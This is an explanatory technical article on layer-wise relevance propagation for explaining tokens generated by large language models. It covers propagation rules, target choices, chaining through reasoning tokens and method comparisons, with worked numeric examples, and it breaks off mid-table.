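# Applying relevance propagation to large language models during text generation

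## How relevance propagation explains a predicted token

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods for explaining a single output of a neural network. It starts from one number the network computed, such as the score a language model gives a candidate next word, and divides it backward through the layers until each part of the input has a positive or negative share, called its *relevance*. When a model answers a question about a document, the relevance scores show which words of the document raised the answer's score and which lowered it. LRP was first used on image classifiers in 2015, and applying it to a language model requires some knowledge of which numbers in the model can be divided.

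### How a decoder produces text

Language models generate text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model takes the whole context (the prompt plus everything generated so far) and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling step picks one token and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the decoder-only transformer as the standard architecture for language models, used in the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, though OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 or GPT-5. LRP needs the model's weights and every intermediate value, so outside researchers run it on models with public weights, such as Llama.

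*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the decoder as a running sum, which makes it convenient to separate out each part's contribution. Each token starts as an embedding, a vector from a learned table. In each layer, attention heads and a feed-forward network add further vectors to it. The running total at a given position is called the residual stream.

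An attention head moves information between positions. For the token at position i it computes a query vector from the residual stream at i, and for every position j up to and including i it computes a key vector and a value vector. The better the query matches the key, the larger the attention weight aᵢⱼ. A softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into positive weights with a sum of one, fixes the scale. The head then adds this weighted sum to the stream at i:

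Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, and f(xⱼ) is its value vector multiplied by one more matrix. Each position contributes the information in its values, and the queries and keys determine how much it contributes.

A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a non-linear function, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The outputs of the non-linear function are the layer's neurons. Each neuron scales one fixed vector, and the layer adds all the scaled vectors to the stream. Normalisation steps rescale the stream before each block.

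After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream at the final position into one raw score, or *logit*, for each vocabulary token. A softmax over the logits gives the probabilities. An explanation also needs a *target*, the number it explains. The simplest choice is the logit of the token that the model produced.

Since every component adds to the residual stream and the unembedding is linear, the logit is a sum with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward layer and one for the embedding at the final position. This sum is useful, but it doesn't trace the logit back to the words of the prompt. A head in layer 20 may supply a large term, but the vectors it combined depend on nineteen earlier layers and the whole context, so its term has to be divided further among those inputs.

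### Dividing the score backward

The rules for doing so leave more freedom than one might expect. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, defined LRP by conditions that a solution has to meet. A unit, meaning a single number in one of the network's vectors, adds up the relevance that arrives from all the later units it fed during the forward pass. It then distributes exactly that total among the units that fed it. If every unit meets both conditions, the total stays the same from one layer to the next. This is *conservation*:

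logit = total relevance in the last layer = … = total relevance of the input

Each dimension of a token's embedding has its own relevance, and the token's score is the sum of these relevances. The scores of all context tokens for one target token form a *relevance map*.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, give an example from question answering. The prompt held a passage on Mount Everest and asked how high a 1922 expedition had climbed. The model had written that the expedition "reached 8," and its next token was "3". Starting from the logit of that "3", their variant of LRP gave the context tokens scores between about −4 and 4, with the highest on the correct token in the passage. (It is one chosen example, so it shows what a map looks like and proves little about how good maps are in general.)

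For a linear layer, where output unit j has the value zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ, the usual way to divide is the epsilon rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) ] · Rⱼ

Unit j passes relevance to input i in proportion to i's contribution to zⱼ. The small positive constant ε keeps the denominator away from zero.

For example, an output unit might have two inputs and no bias. The first input has the value 2 and the weight 3, so it contributes 6. The second has the value 1 and the weight −2, so it contributes −2. The output is 4. If this output is the target, its relevance is also 4. With ε set to zero for now, the first input receives (6/4) × 4 = 6 and the second receives (−2/4) × 4 = −2. The two add up to 4, as conservation requires. If the first input also fed another output unit and received −1 from it, its total relevance would be 6 − 1 = 5.

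Small changes to the example show where relevance can go missing and how its sign can turn:

| Change to the example | Relevance at the output | First input | Second input | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | −2 | 0 |
| ε = 0.04 | 4 | 5.94 | −1.98 | 0.04 |
| Bias of 1, so the output is 5 | 5 | 6 | −2 | 1 |
| Output unit has relevance −2 | −2 | −3 | 1 | 0 |

The constant ε makes the calculation more stable but loses some relevance. Suppose two inputs contribute 6 and −5.9 to an output of 0.1, and the output has a relevance of 1. Without ε, the inputs would receive 60 and −59. With ε = 0.1, they receive 30 and −29.5. These values are still large, and they sum to 0.5, so half of the relevance is lost.

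Biases also absorb relevance, so under LRP the token scores sum exactly to the logit only if all the model's biases are zero, as Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. They suggest setting the biases to zero to check one's code. Llama and several other recent models leave out most bias terms, so this matters less for them than it did for older networks.

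Conservation alone does not make an explanation good. Bach and colleagues show this with a rule that splits the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. In the example above, it would assign 3 to the first input and 1 to the second. The total is still 4, but the second input appears to support an output that it lowered. The quality of an explanation therefore depends heavily on the rule chosen for each operation. Transformers contain operations for which the epsilon rule alone is not enough (the softmax, products of two computed quantities, normalisation).

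### Reading the sign

Positive relevance marks evidence for the target, and negative relevance evidence against it. *What is relevant in a text document?*, an early application to text classifiers, interprets the scores this way and treats an input with a score near zero as uninvolved. With a language model, evidence "for" the target means only that the token raised the chosen logit, so a false statement in the prompt can have high positive relevance for a false answer.

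The sign of an input's relevance depends on the whole route from input to output. In the last row of the table, the output unit counts against the target, so the input that lowered that unit has positive relevance. Relevance can be read as a percentage of the output only when little of it cancels out. In the plain example, one input has a relevance of 6 out of a total of 4, or 150 per cent, because the other has −2. Cancellation can also occur within a token. Its score is a sum over dimensions, so a score near zero may result from large positive and negative values.

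### Why attention weights are not enough

Attention weights alone don't show how much each position contributes to a prediction, even though the model already computes them and they link each position to the earlier ones. In the weighted sum above, a head takes aᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ) from position j, so a large weight contributes almost nothing if the vector f(xⱼ) has almost no length.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured attention weights and the lengths of the vectors they multiply in BERT, an older transformer that processes a whole passage at once. Across 992 Wikipedia sequences, the separator tokens required by BERT's input format had very large attention weights. But their vectors were short where the weights were large (a rank correlation of −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary tokens), so the separators contributed little. This fits an earlier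 finding by Clark and colleagues that changing the weights on separators didn't affect BERT's predictions. Vector length also reduced the contribution of common words. Rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while attention weights showed almost no relation to word frequency. These numbers may not hold for a decoder, but the arithmetic behind them is the same.

Correcting for vector length solves only part of the problem. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show that a word counted against the answer. They are also the same for every candidate token. Achtibat and colleagues further object that attention weights leave out the feed-forward layers, where earlier studies located much of a model's factual knowledge.

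### Other ways of scoring the context

Several other methods produce a score per token, and they do not all measure the same thing.

- Gradient times input multiplies each embedding by the gradient of the target with respect to it and sums over the dimensions. The gradient is the rate at which the target changes when the input changes slightly.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient at points along a straight line from a neutral baseline input to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two. Achtibat and colleagues used 20 points.
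- Attention rollout averages the attention weights over the heads of each layer, adds an identity matrix to stand for the residual stream, and multiplies the resulting matrices from layer to layer.
- Leave-one-out deletes a token, runs the model again and records how far the target falls.
- Other perturbation methods vary this idea. SHAP, which comes from game theory, estimates a token's average effect over many combinations of present and absent tokens. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs on altered inputs. AtMan leaves the text alone and suppresses the attention that a token receives inside the model.
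- ALTI-Logit, like LRP, divides up the logit itself. It traces the attention part back to the input tokens but goes no further back through the feed-forward layers.

Gradient times input is the method most closely related to LRP. On a linear layer it gives exactly the same result as the epsilon rule with ε at zero. In the worked example, the gradients are 3 and −2 and the inputs are 2 and 1, so the products are again 6 and −2. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, traced the differences between the two methods to attention heads and normalisation layers, where gradient times input fails to conserve relevance. On one transformer that classified handwritten digits, the summed scores moved in almost the opposite direction to the output they were meant to equal. More generally, Arras and colleagues say that gradients explain how the logit would respond to a slight change,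 while decomposition methods explain the logit's value. Decomposition requires simplifications, such as treating some computed quantities as constants.

Leave-one-out tests a token's causal effect more directly, because it reruns the model without that token. However, it needs a separate run for every token, and it can miss the importance of a fact that the context states twice, because deleting either copy leaves the other in place.

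### From image classifiers to language models

Bach and colleagues tested LRP on image classifiers, producing heatmaps over pixels. Ding and colleagues applied it to neural machine translation in 2017, and Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used it to rank the attention heads of a translation model. They propagated the logit of the top-ranked next token back to the heads of the encoder, the half of the model that processes the source sentence, and averaged each head's share of the relevance over all generation steps. In every layer, a few heads received far more relevance than the rest. Many of these had identifiable roles, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object. In the first layer, the most relevant head pointed to the rarest words in the sentence. Its attention was rarely concentrated on one token, so ranking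 heads by peak attention weight would have placed it low.

They checked the ranking by removing heads with a separate pruning method. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model lowered its BLEU score, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations, by only 0.15 points. The specialised heads were pruned last. This supports the ranking, with two reservations. The encoder kept training during the pruning, so the result reflects which heads translation needs as much as which heads the original model used. The ranking also relied on propagation rules from Ding and colleagues, and Achtibat and colleagues later showed that those rules break conservation when two computed matrices are multiplied.

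In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed a remedy, a variant called CP-LRP that treats the attention weights as constants and sends relevance only through the value vectors. It beat the competing methods on most of their tests, which involved classifying sentiment and emotion in text, handwritten digits and molecules. They did not test it on text generation. Because CP-LRP holds the weights constant, queries and keys receive no relevance, so the map cannot show why a head attended where it did.

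AttnLRP, the 2024 variant by Achtibat and colleagues, also sends relevance through the attention weights and the softmax. In their tests, it outscored CP-LRP on both LLaMa 2-7b, which has seven billion parameters, and Mixtral 8x7b, a mixture-of-experts model in which a routing network selects the feed-forward networks that process each token.

Relevance propagation also scores hidden units, and the same paper uses those scores to study individual neurons. When the small model Phi-1.5 completed the prompt "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", one neuron in layer 17 stood out for its relevance. The sentences that activated it most strongly were about cold. Achtibat and colleagues then switched this neuron off and amplified one associated with sweets, and the model placed ice bears among the sugary treats of a candy store. The result shows that relevance scores can be used to find units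 worth manipulating, but because they changed both neurons at once, it leaves open how much the cold neuron mattered by itself.

Later work still uses these rules. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies them to models that process images as well as text. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses them to study failures on realistic benchmarks. It acknowledges that AttnLRP relaxes strict conservation, because the softmax rule absorbs some relevance, much as a bias does. It uses AttnLRP anyway, arguing that its scores match the model's behaviour better than those of the alternatives.

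## Choosing which part of a generated answer to explain

LRP explains one number at a time, but a generated answer results from many. Someone who wants to explain an answer therefore has to choose which number to start from, how many tokens it should cover, and how to handle relevance assigned to words the model wrote. These choices can change the sign of a score or which word ranks highest, even when the propagation rules stay the same.

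### Logits, log-probabilities and contrasts

The logit of the generated token can contain relevance that has nothing to do with the prediction. The softmax exponentiates every logit and divides by the total. If every logit rises by the same constant c, each exponential grows by the factor eᶜ, the total grows by the same factor, and the two cancel:

exp(zᵥ + c) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ + c) = exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

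Adding a constant c to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the single logit being explained by c. LRP then distributes c more relevance, which goes to whatever supplied the constant.

Suppose the vocabulary holds only two tokens, A and B, and three numbers reach the unembedding matrix at the final position:

| Input | Value | Weight for A | Weight for B | Relevance for A's logit | Relevance for A minus B |
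|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 14 | 1 |

The third input adds 10 to both logits, so A's probability is 73 per cent with or without it. However, this input has the highest relevance for A's logit.

A contrastive target avoids this by starting from the difference between two logits. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* writes it as

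Δ = z_A − z_B = h · (w_A − w_B)

where h is the final hidden state and w_A and w_B are the unembedding vectors of the two tokens. A constant added to both logits drops out. In the table, the third input falls to zero, and so does the first, which supports A and B equally. The second input changes sign. It lowers A's logit by 2, but it lowers B's by 3, so on balance it favours A.

A token's logit is the right target for explaining what raised its score, while the difference between two logits is the right target for explaining why the model scored one token above a particular alternative. In the Everest example of Achtibat and colleagues, words that signal a height presumably raise the logits of all the digits. Explaining the difference between the logits of "3" and another digit would cancel much of this shared effect and leave the evidence for "3" in particular.

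The map then depends on which alternative someone chooses. For benchmark failures, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* uses the highest-ranked alternative that puts the model back on a correct path when it replaces the wrong token. It also requires the logits of the two tokens to differ by more than 1. This difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a difference of 1 makes one token about 2.7 times as likely as the other. Much smaller differences may be numerical noise, since running a model in 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic can shift logits by up to about 0.5.

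A third option is to explain the token's log-probability. This equals its logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits, so the constant cancels here too. Its gradient with respect to h is w_A − Σᵥ pᵥwᵥ, where pᵥ is the probability of token v. Multiplying this gradient by h contrasts A with the probability-weighted average of the whole vocabulary, including A, so there is no need to choose an alternative token.

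The drawback is that little relevance is left to distribute when the model is confident. In the two-token example, the average logit is 13.73, which leaves only 0.27 of A's 14. As the probability of A approaches one, the average approaches A's logit and the relevance shrinks towards zero. Achtibat and colleagues warn of such vanishing gradients when propagation starts from a softmax at the output. They also note that the map depends on temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax, because changing the temperature changes the probabilities.

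A target does not have to concern a particular token. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to score how context tokens affect the whole predicted distribution, or how certain the model is. In token-removal tests, these two targets beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The paper's methods are not LRP, but a target of this kind would suit a question about why a model was uncertain.

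### One token or a whole phrase

Many answers take several tokens. The height in the Everest example did, and a separate map for each digit would not necessarily show what supported the number as a whole. For a phrase, log-probabilities have an advantage over logits, because they add up to something meaningful:

log p(phrase) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses this sum as the target for a span of tokens, and *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses it for an entire output. A sum of logits has no comparable meaning because each logit may contain its own arbitrary constant. It can also give a predictable "the" as much weight as the number in the answer that the reader cares about.

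LRP can handle a summed target in one backward pass. The epsilon rule and AttnLRP's softmax rule are both linear in the relevance they receive, so doubling the relevance at the output doubles it at each input. Starting from all the target tokens together therefore gives the sum of their separate relevance maps, while computing each map separately takes one pass per token.

The sum can also hide an input's influence on individual tokens. If a name in the prompt has a relevance of 3 for the first token of a phrase and −3 for the second, its relevance for the whole phrase is zero. Separate maps for each token are safer for investigating one wrong digit, while a summed map is more useful for finding which passage supports a statement.

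Contrasting two phrases is harder than contrasting two tokens, because the phrases share a context only up to the first token where they differ. After that token, the model processes different text for each phrase, so the difference between their scores no longer comes from one hidden state. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* explains only the earliest wrong token and leaves phrases to future work.

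A summed log-probability is never positive, and it is close to zero when the model is confident in the answer, which leaves little to distribute among the prompt tokens. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead distributes the difference between two scores of the same stored response, one with the real prompt and one with the prompt tokens under study replaced by end-of-text tokens. If the response has a log-probability of −10 with the real prompt and −40 with the masked one, the method distributes the difference of 30 among the masked tokens, using rules that make the shares add up to exactly 30. The result depends on the choice of replacement, and a prompt full of end-of-text tokens is an unusual input for a model.

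Perturbation methods can also treat a whole text as the output to explain. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends LIME and SHAP in this way to summaries and answers to questions. These methods score parts of the context without needing a propagation rule for each operation in the model.

### A second pass over the finished text

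Most users of LRP let the model finish its answer, then run the prompt and answer through it together and compute relevance on that pass. Since a decoder never attends to later positions, this single forward pass reproduces every prediction the model made while generating the answer, apart from rounding differences.

Suppose the prompt has five tokens and the answer has three. The logits for the three answer tokens come from positions five, six and seven, each one step before the token it predicts. To explain the second answer token, LRP starts from that token's logit at position six. The model doesn't sample again when it computes these logits, because the answer is already part of its input. The input should contain the original token IDs, since converting the answer to text and back can split it into different tokens. The numerical precision should also match the precision used during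 generation, because of the shifts mentioned above.

To avoid repeating work, generation software usually keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens and runs only the new token through the layers. It discards the other intermediate values, which LRP needs. Computing relevance at every decoding step would therefore require either storing those values, which takes more memory with each token, or rerunning the whole context at each step. Stored values would stay valid because later tokens cannot change them, but each step would still need its own backward pass through all the layers.

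Some methods work step by step. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) combines gradients with query–key similarities to compute a map for the next token's logit at each decoding step, then aggregates over the steps. *OmniTrace* (2026) attributes text to sources in video and audio during generation and assigns each generated token to a sentence, so the scores can be collected by sentence.

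Attribution at each step is worth the extra computation if something has to happen before the answer is complete, such as stopping or steering the model. For an explanation that someone reads afterwards, the second pass also helps in choosing which token to explain, because the most interesting one, such as the first wrong token, may be recognisable only once the whole answer is there.

### Carrying relevance back through generated tokens

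On the second pass, the tokens the model generated earlier are inputs like any others, so they receive relevance too. Some of the relevance that reaches a generated token's position can continue back to the prompt, because the hidden states at that position took in information from the prompt through attention. Relevance that reaches the token's embedding stops there, because the embedding is looked up from the sampled token and LRP does not propagate relevance through the sampling step.

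In long answers, the tokens generated before the final answer can receive most of the relevance. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied AttnLRP to Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on a task that required finding several entities scattered through a long text. They attributed the final answer to everything before it. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning tokens received about 80 per cent of the relevance, rising to over 90 per cent as the reasoning grew longer.

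Pan and colleagues also found that the share of known key tokens ranked in the top tenth of the input fell from 26 per cent to below 10 per cent. They left generated tokens out of this ranking, so reasoning tokens taking the top places can't explain the fall. The relevance that reached the input had become less accurate at identifying the key tokens.

The map correctly shows that the answer depended on the last lines of reasoning, as one would expect of a model that conditions each token on the ones before it. However, it does not show which parts of the prompt led to that reasoning.

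One remedy is to explain the generated tokens as well and chain the results. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) score all earlier tokens for each generated token, set negative scores to zero, and divide each score by the total so that the resulting shares sum to one. A token's chained shares are its direct shares from the prompt plus the chained shares of each earlier generated token, multiplied by that earlier token's share in the current one.

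Take a prompt of three tokens and an answer of two. Token 1 of the answer draws (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) from the prompt. Token 2 draws (0.1, 0.1, 0.2) from the prompt directly and 0.6 from token 1:

| Share of token 2 | Prompt token 1 | Prompt token 2 | Prompt token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Through token 1 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| Chained | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

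The chained shares again sum to one. The third prompt token has the largest direct share, but after chaining, the first prompt token has the largest share, about half the total.

For longer answers, Walker and Ewetz put all the shares in a matrix A, with one row for each token, and compute A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. This equals A + A² + A³ + …, the sum over routes with one step, two steps and so on. The series ends because no token depends on a later one.

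#### What chaining assumes

The calculation assumes that whatever made token 1 likely also accounts for its effect on token 2, in the same proportions, but this assumption can fail. For example, one word in the prompt might make token 1 a number, while another determines which number. If token 2 depends only on token 1 being a number, chaining still assigns relevance to both words. Walker and Ewetz acknowledge that their linear scheme is an abstraction and does not describe the model's internal computation.

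When tokens are sampled, the shares of token 1 explain its score, but a random draw selected it. If the model gave token 1 a probability of 0.3, the same prompt would lead to a different token 70% of the time, yet the chain still passes all of token 1's share back to the prompt, as if the prompt had fully determined the choice. This is less of a problem with greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most likely token.

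A more practical problem is that positive and negative scores can nearly cancel, which makes the shares very large. Suppose token 2 has a relevance of 5 from token 1 and −4.9 from the prompt. The total is 0.1, so dividing by it turns these scores into shares of 50 and −49. Later steps multiply these shares together, so three links with a share of 50 would give 125,000. Setting negative scores to zero before dividing prevents this but discards all evidence against a token. Dividing by the sum of absolute values would also keep the numbers bounded and preserve the signs, but the shares would no longer sum to one.

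Walker and Ewetz tested their scheme without clipping negative scores or normalising. In one example, unnormalised scores grew until they obscured the sentences under study, and negative scores made the signs alternate along the chain. The differences were less dramatic when averaged over 100 questions put to Qwen3-8B. In a deletion test, the full scheme did clearly better than the relaxed versions with scores from a perturbation method, but with scores from attention and gradients, leaving out the normalisation gave very slightly better results. The main reason to clip and normalise is therefore stability.

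#### Does chaining find the right sources?

Walker and Ewetz compared chained scores with scores that kept only the direct influence of the prompt. They used five base methods, none of them LRP, on four models with three to eight billion parameters. The chained scores did better in all 120 deletion comparisons, although some margins were tiny.

Another test, on arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences, measured how many of the necessary sentences received roughly equal shares of the attribution. Chaining improved the result in 17 of 20 cases. On Qwen3-8B, the figure rose from 0.23 to 0.43 with the perturbation method but barely changed with integrated gradients. Any attribution method can fill the rows of the matrix, so AttnLRP could be used, but these results don't show how much chaining would improve it.

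Pan and colleagues avoid building the whole matrix. Their method, FlashTrace, treats the final answer as one block and scores the context for it. It then uses the scores of the reasoning tokens as weights for a second target, and repeats this for a few hops. Even one hop improved the results. The scores measure how much a source vector contributes to the size of the vector it feeds into, and they are never negative, so they cannot cancel out.

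*Tokengeist* (2026) applies the same idea to conversations between a user and an AI agent, tracing each assistant turn back through its own context. On one benchmark, this raised the share of true source turns found from 18 to 87 per cent, averaged over four models and two attention-based scorers. But a text-similarity search that doesn't use the model's internals also improved, from 39.8 to 76.5 per cent. So a good part of the gain comes from following the links between the texts, and finding the right source is weak evidence that a method has traced what the model computed.

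As an alternative to chaining, Liang and colleagues include the reasoning in the target, so a prompt word receives credit for its effect on every line of the response. This explains the reasoning and the answer together, so a word that prompted a useless detour in the reasoning also receives credit.

Their comparison on Qwen3-8B includes AttnLRP and FlashTrace. The table gives the percentage of annotated evidence that each method ranked highly, or, for HotpotQA, the percentage of questions for which it found every supporting fact:

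| Task | AttnLRP | FlashTrace, three hops | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding two keys among distractors | 21.5 | 46.3 | 67.2 |
| Following variable assignments (mean of four tasks) | 79.0 | 76.6 | 87.8 |
| HotpotQA, questions that combine facts | 87.5 | 75.0 | 85.4 |

Liang and colleagues ran this comparison for their own method. HotpotQA had only 48 questions, so the gap between 87.5 and 85.4 is a single question. Still, AttnLRP without chaining did well on two of the three rows. Whether relevance gets stuck in the reasoning seems to depend heavily on the task.

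### From vectors to a readable map

Summing a token's relevances over its embedding dimensions, often thousands of them, preserves the total relevance. Taking the length of the relevance vector instead would discard the sign, and the token scores would no longer add up to the relevance propagated from the target.

Long contexts usually require combining token scores into scores for sentences or paragraphs. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines the task so that the sources may be tokens, sentences or paragraphs, and may cover only part of the input. Liang and colleagues sum the token scores within a sentence, which preserves the total but favours long sentences. Walker and Ewetz average them. For example, a 20-token sentence with a total relevance of 4 ranks above a four-token sentence with a total of 2 when scores are summed, but below it when they are averaged, since the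 averages are 0.2 and 0.5. The sum is the natural choice for measuring how much a passage contributed, while the average is better for finding where relevance is concentrated.

Dropping negative token scores before summing, rather than after, can also change how sentences rank. Suppose one sentence has token scores of 3, −2 and 1, and another has 2.5 and 0.5. Their sums are 2 and 3, so the second ranks higher. Dropping the negative score first changes the sums to 4 and 3, so the first ranks higher. Huang and Chan keep only positive scores throughout. Liang and colleagues, whose method is built around signed scores, also sum only the positive ones when they rank sentences for HotpotQA. Dropping negative scores is hard to justify with a contrastive target, because they are the evidence for the alternative.

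Attention sinks, which are tokens that draw heavy attention whatever they mean, can make other tokens' relevance scores hard to see. They are usually the first tokens in the text. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* reports that the beginning-of-text marker and other special tokens often receive disproportionately large relevance as a result. If the first token scores 40 and the others score 4, −2 and 1, dividing everything by 40 makes the other three almost invisible. The study excludes special tokens from the scaling and divides by the largest absolute score among the rest, which gives 1, −0.5 and 0.25. It still shows the special tokens in grey, which seems wise because readers would otherwise not know that most of the relevance lay outside the coloured words.

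*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* also excludes punctuation and formatting marks to reduce noise. Excluding them is reasonable for ordinary prose but risky for code or instructions about format. In one failure in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, the model should have begun its next line with double angle brackets, and the brackets in the prompt were among the tokens that mattered most.

Dividing each map by its own maximum also hides the size of the target, so a map for a logit difference of 1 looks as strong as a map for a difference of 10. Comparisons between methods can go wrong for a similar reason. Huang and Chan examined a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, and found that methods with higher average scores could do better just because they kept more of the text. Printing the unscaled target value and the excluded tokens' relevance next to each map lets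 a reader judge how much relevance the colours represent.

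## Propagation rules for attention, normalisation and gated layers

The epsilon rule covers a transformer's linear layers, but its activation functions, products, softmaxes and normalisation steps need their own rules. CP-LRP and AttnLRP share some of these rules and differ mostly in whether they assign relevance to attention weights.

### Deriving a rule from a Taylor expansion

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by a linear one around a chosen reference point. For an output fⱼ with inputs xᵢ, it gives

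fⱼ(x) = Σᵢ Jⱼᵢ xᵢ + bⱼ

where Jⱼᵢ is the slope of output j with respect to input i at the reference point. The remainder bⱼ holds whatever the linear terms miss, including the approximation error. Achtibat and colleagues derive their rules from this equation. If output j has relevance R′ⱼ, multiplying both sides by R′ⱼ / fⱼ(x) splits that relevance into one share per input and one for the remainder. Input i then collects its shares from all the outputs it feeds:

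Rᵢ = Σⱼ Jⱼᵢ xᵢ · R′ⱼ / fⱼ(x)

For a linear layer, the slopes are the weights and the remainder is the bias, so the rule is the epsilon rule with ε = 0. For a nonlinear function expanded at its actual input, the rule is gradient times input for that step alone.

The remainder is difficult to handle. Letting it absorb relevance breaks strict conservation. Dropping it and rescaling the linear terms can flip signs, because the linear terms may add up to a negative number when the output is positive. Sharing it equally among the inputs preserves the total, but can produce very large relevance values if an input of zero receives relevance, because the preceding layer then divides by that zero plus the small stabiliser ε. For example, if contributions of 3 and −3 cancelled to produce the zero, and it receives a relevance of 1, then with ε at 10⁻⁶ the two contributions receive 3 million and −3 million.

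Dividing the remainder among the inputs is safe when zero inputs always produce a zero output, since a zero output has no relevance to pass on. Activation functions, products and normalisation meet this condition, but the softmax does not.

### Activation functions

An activation function such as SiLU, x / (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns one number into another. Expanding it at its input and ignoring the remainder gives erratic results. For an output relevance of 1, an input of 1 receives 1.27, while an input of −2 receives −0.76. The sign flips in the second case even though the input alone determines the output.

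The identity rule gives the remainder to that single input as well, so all the relevance passes through unchanged:

Rᵢ = R′ᵢ

Arras and colleagues point out that SiLU and the similar function GELU return zero for an input of zero, so the rule causes no division problem.

### Products and gated layers

Attention multiplies queries by keys, then attention weights by values. Expanding a product a · b at its actual inputs gives two linear terms, each equal to ab, and a remainder of −ab. Assigning each factor its full linear term therefore doubles the relevance. The early rules of Ding and colleagues broke conservation in this way because they applied the epsilon rule to both factors, each time treating the other as a fixed weight.

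Sharing the remainder equally leaves each factor with ab − ab/2, which is half the product:

R_a = R_b = R′ / 2

Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, give the same split. If both factors start at zero and are restored one at a time, the product stays at zero until the second one is restored, so that factor gets all the credit. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each factor half the product, regardless of the factors' sizes. In 0.001 × 1,000, for example, each factor receives 0.5.

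In a matrix product, each output is a sum of such products, Oⱼₚ = Σᵢ Aⱼᵢ Vᵢₚ. AttnLRP first divides the relevance among the terms with the epsilon rule and then halves each term's share. The attention weight Aⱼᵢ therefore receives

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ Aⱼᵢ Vᵢₚ · R′ⱼₚ / (2Oⱼₚ + ε)

and the value Vᵢₚ receives the same expression summed over j. Queries and keys work the same way, because each attention score is also a sum of products. Since the rule splits one pair at a time, the shares of three multiplied quantities can depend on the order of multiplication, as You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, demonstrate.

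The feed-forward layers of Llama 2 and Mixtral contain another product. They compute two vectors from the same input and multiply them entry by entry:

SiLU(W₁x) ⊙ W₂x

The SiLU branch acts as a gate that scales the other branch. AttnLRP gives each branch half the relevance, passes the gate's half through SiLU with the identity rule, and uses the epsilon rule for W₁ and W₂. Ali and colleagues did not discuss gated layers when they proposed CP-LRP, so Achtibat and colleagues extended it for their comparison. Their extension holds the gate constant and sends all the relevance through W₂x, so a word receives no relevance for increasing the gate's value.

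### The softmax

The softmax turns scores xᵢ into weights sᵢ. Raising one score raises its own weight and lowers all the others. The slope of weight j is sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) with respect to its own score and −sⱼsᵢ with respect to another score xᵢ. Inserting these slopes into the general formula and adding up what each score receives gives AttnLRP's rule:

Rᵢ = xᵢ (R′ᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

The bracket compares the relevance that weight i received with the share it would have received if the total relevance were split in proportion to the weights. It is positive when the weight received more than that share.

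AttnLRP lets the remainder absorb relevance at the softmax. When all N scores are zero, the softmax still outputs 1/N for each weight, and no score accounts for that output, so Achtibat and colleagues treat it like a bias. Using LLaMa 2-7b and the Everest question from their paper, they also tried applying the identity rule to the softmax and sharing the remainder equally. These alternatives produced relevance values as large as 10¹⁵ and maps that looked like random noise, while the values from AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4.

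### A worked example with two keys

Suppose a head attends to two tokens with pre-softmax scores of 2 and 0. Their values are single numbers, 1 and 3. The softmax gives weights of 0.881 and 0.119, so the head's output is

0.881 × 1 + 0.119 × 3 = 1.238

Take this output as the target, so that its relevance is also 1.238. The two variants distribute it as follows (small discrepancies come from rounding):

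| Recipient | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| First value | 0.881 | 0.440 |
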